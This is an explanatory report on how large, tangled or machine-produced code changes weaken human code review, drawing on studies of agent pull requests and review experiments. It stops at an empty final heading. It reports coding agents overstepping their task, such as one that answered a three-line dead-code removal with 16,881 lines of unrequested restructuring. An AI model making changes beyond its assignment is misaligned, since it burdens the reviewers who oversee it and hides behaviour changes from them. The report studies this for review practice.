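# How noise in machine-produced code changes affects the reliability of human approval

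## What a reviewer sees and what approval is meant to establish

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it is merged into the main codebase. The reviewer asks questions, requests corrections, and then approves or declines the change. Many organisations require this approval before any change can be merged. Approval is useful only to the extent that the reviewer noticed what the change does, which gets harder as changes grow longer and more repetitive. AI assistants have made this problem pressing by increasing the amount of code that people must review.

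Formal review began as a meeting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates the first rigorous version to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM set out an inspection procedure with fixed roles, written checklists and a face-to-face session. Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing, but that figure came from small trained teams and can't be applied to one person skimming a web page. Later research found that people caught most defects while preparing alone, and that reviewers who never met found about as many as those who did. Open-source projects circulated changes by email, and GitHub, launched in 2008, popularised the pull request, a proposed set of changes that an author submits for review before it joins the main code. A reviewer today is in effect doing only the preparation step of Fagan's procedure.

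### From edit to merge

The author, either a person or a coding agent (an AI system that edits code and submits changes with little step-by-step direction), works on a separate copy of the code. Software compares this copy with the main code and shows the differences in a display called a diff. The diff marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign, and includes a few unchanged lines around them for context. The basic format has no sign for an altered line, so a line with one changed word appears twice, with the old version marked as removed and the new version as added.

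Google has published a detailed account of what happens next at the company. The author uploads the diff with a written description, and can look it over and collect automated comments before sending it to anyone. Reviewers comment on particular lines and the author uploads a revised version, which may happen several times. Google's *Critique* describes how the company's review tool lets authors and reviewers compare any two versions, so someone on the third round may be reading only what changed since the second. A satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and once the remaining permissions are in place, the author can merge it into the main code. On many projects, according to Kamalı and colleagues, a server also builds the program and runs its tests, and a failure stops the change before anyone reviews it.

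The code that is merged can still differ from the code the reviewer read. Reviewers commonly see how the author's copy differs from the last version it shared with the main code, which has often changed since. *Source*, part of the security standard Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), therefore recommends running the tests on a trial merge of the author's copy and the current main code. For the most security-conscious projects, it also suggests revoking every approval if the author modifies the proposal afterwards. Frequent merging makes this problem worse. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, its main code stays the same for only about a minute at a time, which is too short for anyone to read a fresh diff. Some large organisations collect approved changes in a buffer and merge them together, and SLSA acknowledges that nobody can approve the combined result in advance.

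### What the approval certifies

A single approval covers several judgments, including whether a change matches what was intended and whether it is correct. On intent, Google's reviewers vouch that the code does what its author claims. The highest level of the SLSA standard requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, partly to make it more likely that the code reflects what the organisation wanted. Correctness is a separate judgment because a change can do exactly what its description says and still be wrong, or work perfectly and include something nobody asked for.

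Approval is also meant to establish maintainability, whether other people will be able to understand and modify the code later. Google treats this separately and requires two extra permissions for it, one from an owner of that part of the code and one from an engineer certified in the programming language's house style. In practice, one person usually fills all the roles, and an author who already holds the two extra permissions needs only one colleague's approval.

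Approval also establishes accountability. A second person has consented to the change, and anyone can later read the discussion to learn why the code was written that way. When a coding agent wrote the change, the approver may be the first person to read it. Kamalı and colleagues call review the primary control surface for the quality and accountability of AI-produced code.

None of this is a guarantee. Google treats review as one of several defences and cares more about whether code is understandable than about finding bugs, a task increasingly shared with automated tools. But judging intent is especially demanding when the author claims that behaviour has not changed. If the author says the change adds a button, the reviewer can find the code for it. If the author says "renaming only, same behaviour", the claim covers every line of the diff, and a single exception makes it false.

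### Mechanical changes and behaviour changes

A mechanical change is an edit intended to keep the program's behaviour the same, such as reformatting, renaming, moving or refactoring code. A behaviour change is an edit that makes the program do something observably different for at least one input or condition. An edit is both when it changes behaviour that its author meant to preserve, and reviewers are least prepared for edits of this kind.

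People can disagree about what "observably" covers. The release notes for Apache Commons Text, a Java library for handling text, include several changes that are hard to classify. One changed the type of error an operation raises when it fails. Successful results stayed the same, but a program written to catch the old error would miss the new one. Another made a word-comparison routine stop early when it could, so it gives the same answers sooner. That would make no difference to most callers, though it might to one with a strict deadline. A third deleted an unused error type from a method's declaration, which, according to the notes, preserves "binary compatibility but not source compatibility". Programs already compiled against the library keep running, but some source code that uses it may no longer compile.

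Researchers also have trouble deciding whether a code change alters behaviour. For *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers labelled 183 changes to Java projects as preserving or altering behaviour, and had to settle 41 of them by discussion. Fifteen of the 41 added functionality without touching the existing logic, for instance by opening a private method to outside callers. The team decided to count every such addition as a behaviour change, since new access to the code also creates new ways to misuse it. A stricter or looser rule would have been defensible, and would have changed how some of the changes were labelled.

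### A refactoring that changed behaviour

Ayub and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real edit to Commons Text. The library's StringTokenizer class splits a string into pieces, called tokens, and stores them in an array, whose length Java fixes when it creates the array. The class's `getTokenList()` method returns the tokens as a list. The edit replaced three lines of code and a blank line in this method with one line.

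| Sign | Line | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| − | `final List<String> list = new ArrayList<>(tokens.length);` | creates an empty list with room for every token |
| − | `Collections.addAll(list, tokens);` | copies the tokens into that list |
| − | `return list;` | gives the caller the copy |
| + | `return Arrays.asList(tokens);` | gives the caller a view of the array itself |

The change looks like tidying. The method still returns a list of the same strings in the same order, and a test that compares only the list's contents passes on both versions.

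An `ArrayList` has its own storage and moves to a larger array when it runs out of room, so a caller can add and remove entries freely. `Arrays.asList` instead wraps the array of tokens it receives, whose length cannot change. The specification in *Arrays.asList methods needs better documentation*, from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, therefore describes a fixed-size list. Any call that would change its size leaves the list as it was and throws an `UnsupportedOperationException`, an error that stops the program unless other code handles it.

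Replacing an entry is still allowed, but it can now change the tokenizer's output without raising an error. Under the same specification, a change to the list also changes the array, and vice versa. Programmers call this aliasing, which means that two parts of a program appear to hold separate data but share the same storage. Suppose a tokenizer has split "red green blue", and a caller fetches the list and replaces "red" with "black". With the old code, the caller changes a private copy, and the tokenizer still returns "red" as its first token. With the new code, it returns "black", because its `next()` method reads from the array the caller has just modified. Two callers who each fetch a list will also overwrite each other's entries.

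Apache Commons documents `getTokenList()` as returning an "independent modifiable list", but after the edit the list was neither independent nor modifiable. The second fault was easier to notice, and a user, Sperling, reported in *StringTokenizer#getTokenList does not support #remove* that calls to add and remove entries threw exceptions after an upgrade from version 1.9 to 1.10. Version 1.10.0 came out on 24 September 2022, and the fix came thirteen months later, in version 1.11.0 on 24 October 2023. The release notes for 1.10.0 include the entries "Remove redundant local variable" and "Simplify statements", but no entry mentions `getTokenList()`. The notes also don't name a reviewer, so the case is evidence of how such an edit looks, not of how closely anyone read it. The repaired line, `return new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(tokens));`, copies the view into a new list. It is as compact as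 the faulty line and differs from it only by the wrapper.

### Signal share

Now put the edit inside an invented pull request that renames a variable throughout a program. The old name occurs on 198 lines, and since the diff displays each of them twice, the rename produces 396 changed lines. The `getTokenList()` edit, leaving out the blank line, brings the total to 400. A simple ratio expresses the dilution:

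signal share = changed lines that alter behaviour ÷ all changed lines the reviewer sees

Here the signal share is 4 ÷ 400, or 1%. The same edit in its own pull request would have a signal share of 100% and do users the same harm.

The ratio describes how sparse the relevant lines are, but it is a poor measure of risk because it gives every line equal weight. A diff that rewords 200 messages on a settings page scores 100%, while a large reformatting that also reverses one comparison in a payment check scores close to zero, even though the second could do far more harm. Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly before the review, because the reviewer is still trying to find out which lines alter behaviour. An author or a tool can estimate it, but the estimate is only as good as their analysis of the change.

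A more serious limitation is that, even when a diff has a high signal share, behaviour can change through code that the diff does not contain. The calls that failed for Sperling were in a program that used the library, so a reviewer of the library's diff would not have seen them. A team that adopts a new version of a library may see only one changed line in its own diff, the version number, and none of the consequences. Even a faithful rename can break a program if another file finds the renamed item by looking up its old name as text.

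### Where the noise comes from

Lines that make a behaviour change hard to spot get into a diff in different ways, which need different remedies. The simplest case is a large change. A rename that touches 10,000 lines can have a single purpose and be displayed clearly, but a reviewer who wants to confirm by reading that it contains nothing else still has to read every line.

Mixing purposes can make review less reliable even in a much shorter diff. A tangled change combines several purposes, such as a bug fix and a refactoring, so the reviewer must work out which lines serve which purpose before judging any of them. The description can also direct attention to the wrong check. A reviewer told to expect a rename will check that each new name matches the old one, but that doesn't establish whether `return Arrays.asList(tokens)` is correct.

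The way a diff is displayed can add noise even when the author has changed very little. Common diff programs look for the longest sequence of lines that both versions share in the same order. A block that has moved past other code falls outside that sequence, so it appears as a deletion in the old place and an addition in the new one. If an author moves a 50-line method to the bottom of a file and alters one line, the diff shows 100 changed lines in the same two colours, but only the old and new forms of the altered line differ in content. If the move is harmless, the signal share is 2%. A display that recognised the move could label it and highlight only those two lines, which would raise the share to 100% without the author rewriting anything.

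## What machine-produced changes look like and how people review them

Signal share falls when a change grows or mixes several purposes, but not all machine-produced changes are large or mixed. At companies that use AI heavily, pull requests have become longer and more numerous. In open-source projects, coding agents have often submitted smaller changes than people do. Most of the evidence comes from records of what teams submitted and merged. These records are large and cover real work, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same months.

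### More pull requests, and longer ones

At Meta, the average diff merged by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and each developer produced 51% more diffs a month. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs to coding agents. If the increases in diff size and number apply to the same developers, each of them was producing about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same year, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

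Meta cites these figures in its case for RADAR, a system it built to approve low-risk changes without a human reviewer. The percentages also don't show how large the diffs were to begin with. A diff that grows from 20 lines to 41 is still easy to read, but one that grows from 400 to 824 may never be read closely.

Another company's records do include the starting point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. The developers used two commercial tools, Cursor and Claude Code. Several new Claude models came out during the study period, the last being Opus 4.6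 in February 2026, but the company's logs don't record which model anyone used.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share with ten changed lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, while the share with 500 or more rose from 10% to 14%. Half of all pull requests had 61 changed lines or fewer, which is still short enough to read in one sitting. Much of the extra burden therefore came from the number of pull requests, though the long ones are a separate problem.

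AI probably caused much of this growth, but the exact share is unknown. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it AI caused.

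Jellyfish Research's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports a smaller difference in size among customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. It compares companies week by week according to how regularly their engineers use AI. Going from no use to use on every coding day is associated with a rise from 74.8 to 88.4 added lines per pull request, or 18.2%. This is a correlation, and companies that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways that affect the size of their changes.

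In open-source data, by contrast, merged pull requests from people tended to add more lines, delete more lines and touch more files than those from coding agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people, using the November 2025 version of AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests. The agents include OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, in the versions available at the time.

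The researchers measured the size of these differences with Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen human pull request is larger than a randomly chosen agent one, minus the chance that it is smaller. Zero means that neither group tends to be larger. The value was 0.28 for added lines, a small difference, and 0.45 for deleted lines, a moderate one. The numbers of commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request, are harder to interpret. Ogenrwot and Businge write that human pull requests often have more commits, but their totals average about 18 per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. A few agent pull requests with very many commits could explain both results, but they do not reconcile the two in the paper.

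Agents might look tidier on GitHub than AI does inside a company for several reasons. The open-source comparison covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any sprawling ones that maintainers rejected. It also excludes pull requests with incomplete diffs, and GitHub can truncate very large diffs, so some of the largest changes are probably missing. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI contributed to about 90% of pull requests by the end, including large features. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written after the mandate had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others. Reviewers therefore can't infer the size of a change from the fact that an agent wrote it, though a team that moves most of its work to AI should expect more to read.

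### What the changes contain

*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents clutter small fixes with unrequested restructuring less than people do, although developers often complain that agents do this.

The researchers used the 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a set of real software issues paired with the fixes that human developers eventually made. They checked that none of the 128 was mainly a request for refactoring. The benchmark's public records include attempts at every issue by three agent frameworks, the programs that let a language model search and edit a codebase. Each framework ran with twelve different models, which gave 4,608 attempts. The researchers removed attempts that were empty or did not fit the code they were meant to change. After two further exclusions, 3,691 patches remained, each a proposed set of edits much like the contents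 of a pull request.

Tian and colleagues then ran RefactoringMiner, a program that recognises more than 100 kinds of refactoring in Java, such as renaming a variable or moving a class. They counted each refactoring as tangled with the fix, since the issues asked for something else. The program found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the human ones, with averages of 0.66 and 1.75 per patch. The share of agent patches with a refactoring ranged from 14.68% to 25.85% across frameworks and from 11.46% to 28.78% across models, so even the highest was below the human share.

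The comparison has some weaknesses. With only 128 human patches, the human share could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. The human patches were the accepted solutions, whereas many of the agents' patches failed, and an agent that barely addresses an issue has fewer opportunities to refactor. The agents used 73 kinds of refactoring and the human developers used 46, but the agents also produced almost thirty times as many patches, so rare kinds had more chances to appear.

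The models are also old. They include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is newer than the first half of 2025. Current agents take on much longer tasks, and the study does not establish whether they refactor more or less than these models did.

A few cases can be extreme even when the average is low. Tian and colleagues describe a GitHub request to remove three lines of dead code, which is code the program never runs. The agent responded with 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. Neither removing dead code nor restructuring should change behaviour, so the intended signal share was zero. To approve the pull request responsibly, someone would have had to establish that none of those lines changed what the program did. In another project, the task was to lengthen a time limit in an unreliable test, and the developers had to tell the agent to "limit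 the changes to absolute minimum".

The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, and neither belongs to the measured sample. The sample itself included two patches that rolled an entire project back to an earlier version, one changing 476 files and the other 111. The researchers excluded both because RefactoringMiner misclassified the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings. Two patches in 3,693 are too few to estimate reliably how often such rollbacks happen, but a team that receives thousands of agent pull requests a month could expect to see some.

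After adjusting for task difficulty, patch size and other factors, the researchers also found that patches with tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, or turning into a program that can run. In one example, an agent wrote the right fix for Google's Gson library but also overwrote the top of the file with unrelated test code. A failure like this wastes time, but projects that build every change automatically will catch it even if the reviewer doesn't. The `getTokenList()` edit in Apache Commons Text was more dangerous because it compiled and looked correct.

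The study is less informative about patches that do compile. Tangled refactoring had no significant association with whether a patch passed the benchmark's tests, but tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to cover. While building RefUntangle, a tool that removes or repairs bad refactorings, Tian and colleagues also asked two language models to judge the refactorings. One model found unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 50% of the patches that contained any, and the other in 71%. These results differ widely, and the researchers did not check the models' judgments against a large set of human ones.

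Agents may also add code that duplicates what a project already has. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar numbers even if their wording differs. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between a new function and an existing one. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

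Duplication is hard to see in review because a diff shows the new function but not the existing one that does the same job. The duplicate may not change behaviour when it is merged, but if someone later corrects one copy without knowing about the other, two parts of the program can start to produce different results. The finding comes from a single project, though, and similarity between functions does not prove that one of them was unnecessary.

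The description that accompanies an agent's change is usually a reasonable summary. Ogenrwot and Businge measured how closely descriptions matched the meaning of their diffs, and agents scored slightly higher than people, at 0.936 against 0.929 on one scale. But a good overall match is little help to a reviewer looking for an exception. In the earlier example of a 400-line diff, the description "renaming only" would fit 396 of the lines, and the other four would barely affect a score for the whole diff.

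### How reviewers respond

At the company with the doubling target, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, mostly through AI reviewers, language-model systems that read a change and comment on, score or approve it.

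He and colleagues also found that substantive reviews, in which a human reviewer wrote a comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer approved without commenting, stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while roughly doubling the number of silent approvals. These figures measure visible activity and are only weak evidence of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully before approving silently or write a trivial comment.

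The proportion of all pull requests that received a substantive human review fell, but reviewers did not neglect AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The number of review rounds was the same.

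This fits with wider evidence that human work limits what AI-written code can achieve. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code shrank considerably by the time software was released. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. A value so far below 1 means that extra AI output is of limited use without more human work. Review is one of the human stages between writing code and releasing it.

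On GitHub, the form of review changes when the author is an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which also used the AIDev collection, reports visible human participation in only 15.9% of 33,596 agent pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Projects differ in how they review everyone's work, so this figure alone doesn't show that agent pull requests are neglected. The researchers also compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects to account for these differences.

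| Within the same projects | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests compared | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Pull requests with visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Human comments that operate other automated tools | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| All other human comments | 65.5% | 93.6% |

People were almost equally likely to take part in reviews of agent and human pull requests, but a quarter of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI. Duma and colleagues treat the comments in the last row as evaluative. Where people took part in the review, the researchers' counts give an average of about 1.4 evaluative comments per agent pull request and 2.4 per human one.

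The difference may not mean that people looked less closely. The evaluative category includes "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", because the researchers couldn't reliably separate these from real criticism. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a specific mistake has evidently read the code, but the comment counts as an instruction. The researchers also did not adjust for the size of the change. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agent changes in the same collection were smaller, so there may have been less to discuss. Duma and colleagues also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, a rule that would have misclassified a large share of the approvals at the company He and colleagues studied.

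Amplifying's more recent *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026. The pull requests came from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, and the sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

Huang and colleagues used a program to classify the emotion in human comments on Python pull requests from a set of 3,858. Most comments were neutral, whether a person or an agent had written the code. Comments on agents' code were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's code, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Citing this result together with their finding on duplication, the researchers suggest that plausible-looking code lowers reviewers' vigilance.

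That explanation is possible, but the researchers didn't test it. They measured tone across many projects but duplication in only one, and they didn't check whether reviewers were pleasant about the particular pull requests that contained duplicates. The tone classifier learned from ordinary English and may misread technical remarks. Reviewers may also stay calm because they see no point in getting angry with a machine, and still review the code carefully.

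Reviewers' own accounts point more directly to lost attention. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, then surveyed others there in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there. Microsoft sells AI tools for writing and reviewing code, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. About 9% of the people invited responded, and most questions went to only some respondents.

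| Experience in review | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

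The last two columns leave out people who saw no change. Descriptions had improved, which agrees with the similarity scores from GitHub, but authors were less able to answer questions about their own code. This removes a shortcut reviewers relied on. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when a colleague had a record of writing working code, but now felt obliged to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it. Another said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

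In the survey, 71% agreed that they now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees saw advantages in leaving small defects to AI reviewers. However, this shift is risky for the kind of edit this report is about. A line such as `return Arrays.asList(tokens)` raises no question of design, and its author's intent was harmless, so someone has to check what the line does. If the human reviewer no longer does this, the check depends on the AI reviewer or the tests.

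Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and 78% of those who were asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not because AI adds to their load.

### Faults that get past review

Reviewers plausibly miss more when they have more to review and review it less thoroughly, but none of these studies measured the detection rate, the fraction of faulty behaviour changes that reviewers notice. Calculating it requires knowing how many faulty changes reviewers received, including those nobody has found yet, and records of ordinary work don't contain that number.

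The number of faults that surface after merging is an imperfect measure of how well reviewers catch them. Suppose a team receives 100 changes in one year, of which 10 are faulty, and its reviewers catch 8. The next year it receives another 100, of which 4 are faulty, and its reviewers catch 2. Two faults get through each year, although the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. A stable count of these faults could therefore mean that reviewers are as effective as before, or that better code is making up for weaker review.

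He and colleagues found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed fairly stable as a share of all pull requests, declining slightly. Reverts per developer rose with AI use to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but the share fell because the number of all pull requests rose faster, to 1.8 times.

The researchers also checked whether the author of each pull request merged after the mandate opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests, and was 5.3 percentage points more likely after one with the AI label than after a comparable one without it. On its own, that result would suggest AI-written code needs more correction.

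Another possible explanation was that authors were busier in general after submitting AI-written work. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with a placebo, an outcome that faulty code should not affect. They chose pull requests that added new features, since a defect in last week's code gives nobody a reason to build something new. Such pull requests were also more likely after AI-written work, by 4.8 points. The paper reports a difference of 0.3 points between the two effects, although subtracting one from the other gives 0.5. Either way, the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result was similar over fourteen days.

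The placebo test is good evidence against a sudden wave of defects that authors noticed and repaired within days, but much weaker evidence about subtle defects. Its margin of error allows for an excess of around two percentage points. The test counts any bug fix in the same repository, even in different code, and excludes repairs by anyone other than the original author. It would also have missed the `getTokenList()` fault, whose fix came thirteen months after the release.

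A larger study by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, has reached a similarly reassuring conclusion. It covers 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells tools to the kind of company in the study, has summarised a preliminary version. According to the summary, AI makes coding faster and code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". The larger sample does not solve the underlying problem, because company records omit faults that nobody has discovered.

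Surveys have the same gap, because respondents can count only the errors they recognise. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they were seeing subtly incorrect code more often. However, one interviewee described an AI-written fix that got past review with an error. It solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail that would have affected them almost all the time. The team realised this only after merging it.

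## How size, mixing and order affect what reviewers catch

Unlike project records, experiments can supply the detection rate. Researchers use seeded changes, which contain faults they planted, so they can count which faults each reviewer found and missed.

A behaviour change can be hard to spot because the diff is long, because it mixes several purposes, or because the relevant file comes late in the list. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Splitting a tangled change by purpose doesn't shorten a 10,000-line rename, and moving the riskiest file to the top leaves the diff as long and as mixed as before. The strength of the experimental evidence varies widely across the three problems and is greatest for length.

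### Longer changes

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2017) describes an experiment in which Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked developers to review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor none of them had worked on. The changes came from the project's history, and the researchers added most of the faults. Fifty people, nearly all professionals, finished all three reviews.

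| Change | Lines shown | Faults present | Average found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature | 31 | 3 | 1.76 (59%) | 8.5 minutes |
| Larger feature | 233 | 10 | 3.50 (35%) | 26.9 minutes |
| Refactoring | 490 | 9 | 3.16 (35%) | 23.9 minutes |

The line counts include every line visible in the new version of the code, even unchanged context, so they cannot be compared with the counts of changed lines used for signal share.

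The fall from 59% to 35% could be because the longer changes contained harder faults. To make a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues put the same kind of fault, a method call with two arguments in the wrong order, into both the small feature and the refactoring. In the small feature, a method called `columnMoved` expects a column's old position followed by its new one, but the faulty call supplied the new position first. Both values are whole numbers, so the code compiles, but the program moves the wrong column's data.

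In the small feature, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the swapped arguments. The refactoring contained two such swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, nine (36%) found one and eight (32%) found the other. Everyone reviewed both the small feature and the refactoring, so the drop can't have come from giving the refactoring to weaker reviewers. None of those 25 who missed the swap in the small feature found either swap in the refactoring.

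Tiredness probably explains little of the drop, even though the small feature always came first. The 25 people who reviewed the refactoring last did about as well on it as the others, with ten finding one swap and eight finding the other. Dropout is a more serious problem. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 42 never finished the experiment, and they had done worse on the small feature than those who stayed. The published rates therefore describe the more capable and persistent reviewers.

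The conditions also differed from ordinary work. The code was unfamiliar, and the reviewers could not talk to the author and had instructions to look only for errors in what the program does. The faults were unusually dense, and one participant said they rarely saw code that bad. The percentages therefore don't predict how many faults a team would catch in its own code. The drop is more informative, because the same people worked under much the same conditions throughout.

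The larger changes were difficult for reasons besides their length. Reviewers found 35% of the faults in the 233-line feature and the same share in the refactoring, which was more than twice as long. The feature had more complicated logic (it scored 83 on a standard count of branching paths through the code, compared with 57 for the refactoring), and much of the refactoring was code that had only moved. The equal rates may be a coincidence, since the two changes contained different faults, but they are a reason not to treat line count as a precise measure of difficulty.

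### Overload or less effort

The swapped arguments were what Baum and colleagues call a delocalised defect, one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The call to `columnMoved` looks fine until the reviewer compares it with the method's definition in another file. The `getTokenList()` edit in Apache Commons Text is also delocalised, because a reviewer has to read code and documentation elsewhere to see that the new line is wrong.

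Comparing distant pieces of code depends on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else. After the reviews, 45 participants took a test that required remembering letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised defects (a correlation of 0.24), but the correlation for other defects was almost exactly zero. A good memory seemed to help but not to be enough, since some people with high scores found few delocalised defects. Time spent reviewing was more strongly associated with finding them, at 0.44.

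If long changes overload the reviewer's memory, people with lower scores should have suffered a larger drop when they moved from the small feature to the refactoring. Baum and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no reliable sign of it, though a test on so few people could easily have missed it.

Reviewers may instead have put less effort into each line. Based on the average times, they covered fewer than four lines a minute for the small feature and about 20 for the refactoring. Reduced effort doesn't explain all of that difference, because moved code is quick to read and reviewers needed time at the start to get used to the program. Still, they spent less than three times as long on a change with almost sixteen times as many lines. The experiment can't distinguish reviewers who tried hard and lost track from those who decided to skim.

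A team would respond differently in each case. A reviewer who loses track needs related code displayed together, or a smaller problem to think about. A reviewer who skims because 40 other reviews are waiting needs more time, and a clearer display may only help them skim faster. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled in the company records described earlier, so skimming is a realistic possibility, but the records don't show which problem is more common.

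### Mixed purposes

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2018) tested whether tangling makes faults harder to find. The 28 reviewers were professional developers and graduate students. The code was a small Java version of an arcade game, and participants first added three features to it to learn their way around.

They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files. One part gave an enemy character new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring that moved a method shared by all the enemies into a common parent class. Fourteen people received both parts in a single pull request, and the other fourteen received them as two pull requests, so only the mixing differed, not the amount of code. The researchers had planted three faults.

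| Outcome, 14 people per group | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 42 opportunities | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Other improvements suggested | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Only the fall in false alarms was statistically significant at the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the tangled version objected that only one class used the refactored method, when other classes used it too. Screen recordings showed that people with separate pull requests more often opened related files before commenting, which may explain the improvement.

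Even the fall in false alarms is weakly supported, because the researchers chose not to correct for testing several outcomes. A common correction for the three kinds of comment would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and the fall would no longer be significant. False alarms waste the author's time but don't let faults through, so reducing them doesn't make approval more reliable in the sense that matters here.

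The study was too small to show that splitting doesn't help reviewers find more faults. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points worse with splitting to 14 points better, assuming every opportunity to find a fault is independent. The experiment would probably have missed a ten-point improvement, which would be valuable to any team. On the same assumption, a study would need nearly 130 reviewers in each group, each looking for three faults, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of faults found.

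Di Biase and colleagues wanted to test whether an earlier, more favourable result by Tao and Kim would hold up. Tao and Kim gave 18 computer science students twelve changes from open-source Java projects. Each student saw six as an ordinary list of files and the other six divided by purpose, and answered questions about what the changes did. The average score rose from 7.9 to 9.4 when the changes were divided, and the students took a similar amount of time either way.

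The results don't necessarily conflict. Tao and Kim compared each student's results with that same student's results, which removes much of the variation between people and makes a small sample more informative. They also asked mainly about understanding, whereas di Biase and colleagues counted faults. A reviewer can understand that a method has moved and still overlook an error in it. Tao and Kim used only changes that their software had split in the same way as human judges, so their result applies to good splits. A bad split could separate two pieces of code that a reviewer needs to compare.

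In *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015), 16 of 20 developers judged an automatic division of their own changes to be correct and complete. Their agreement doesn't establish that reviewers find more faults in split changes, which is plausible but largely untested. Teams have other good reasons to separate a refactoring from a bug fix, such as being able to undo one without the other.

### Position in the file list

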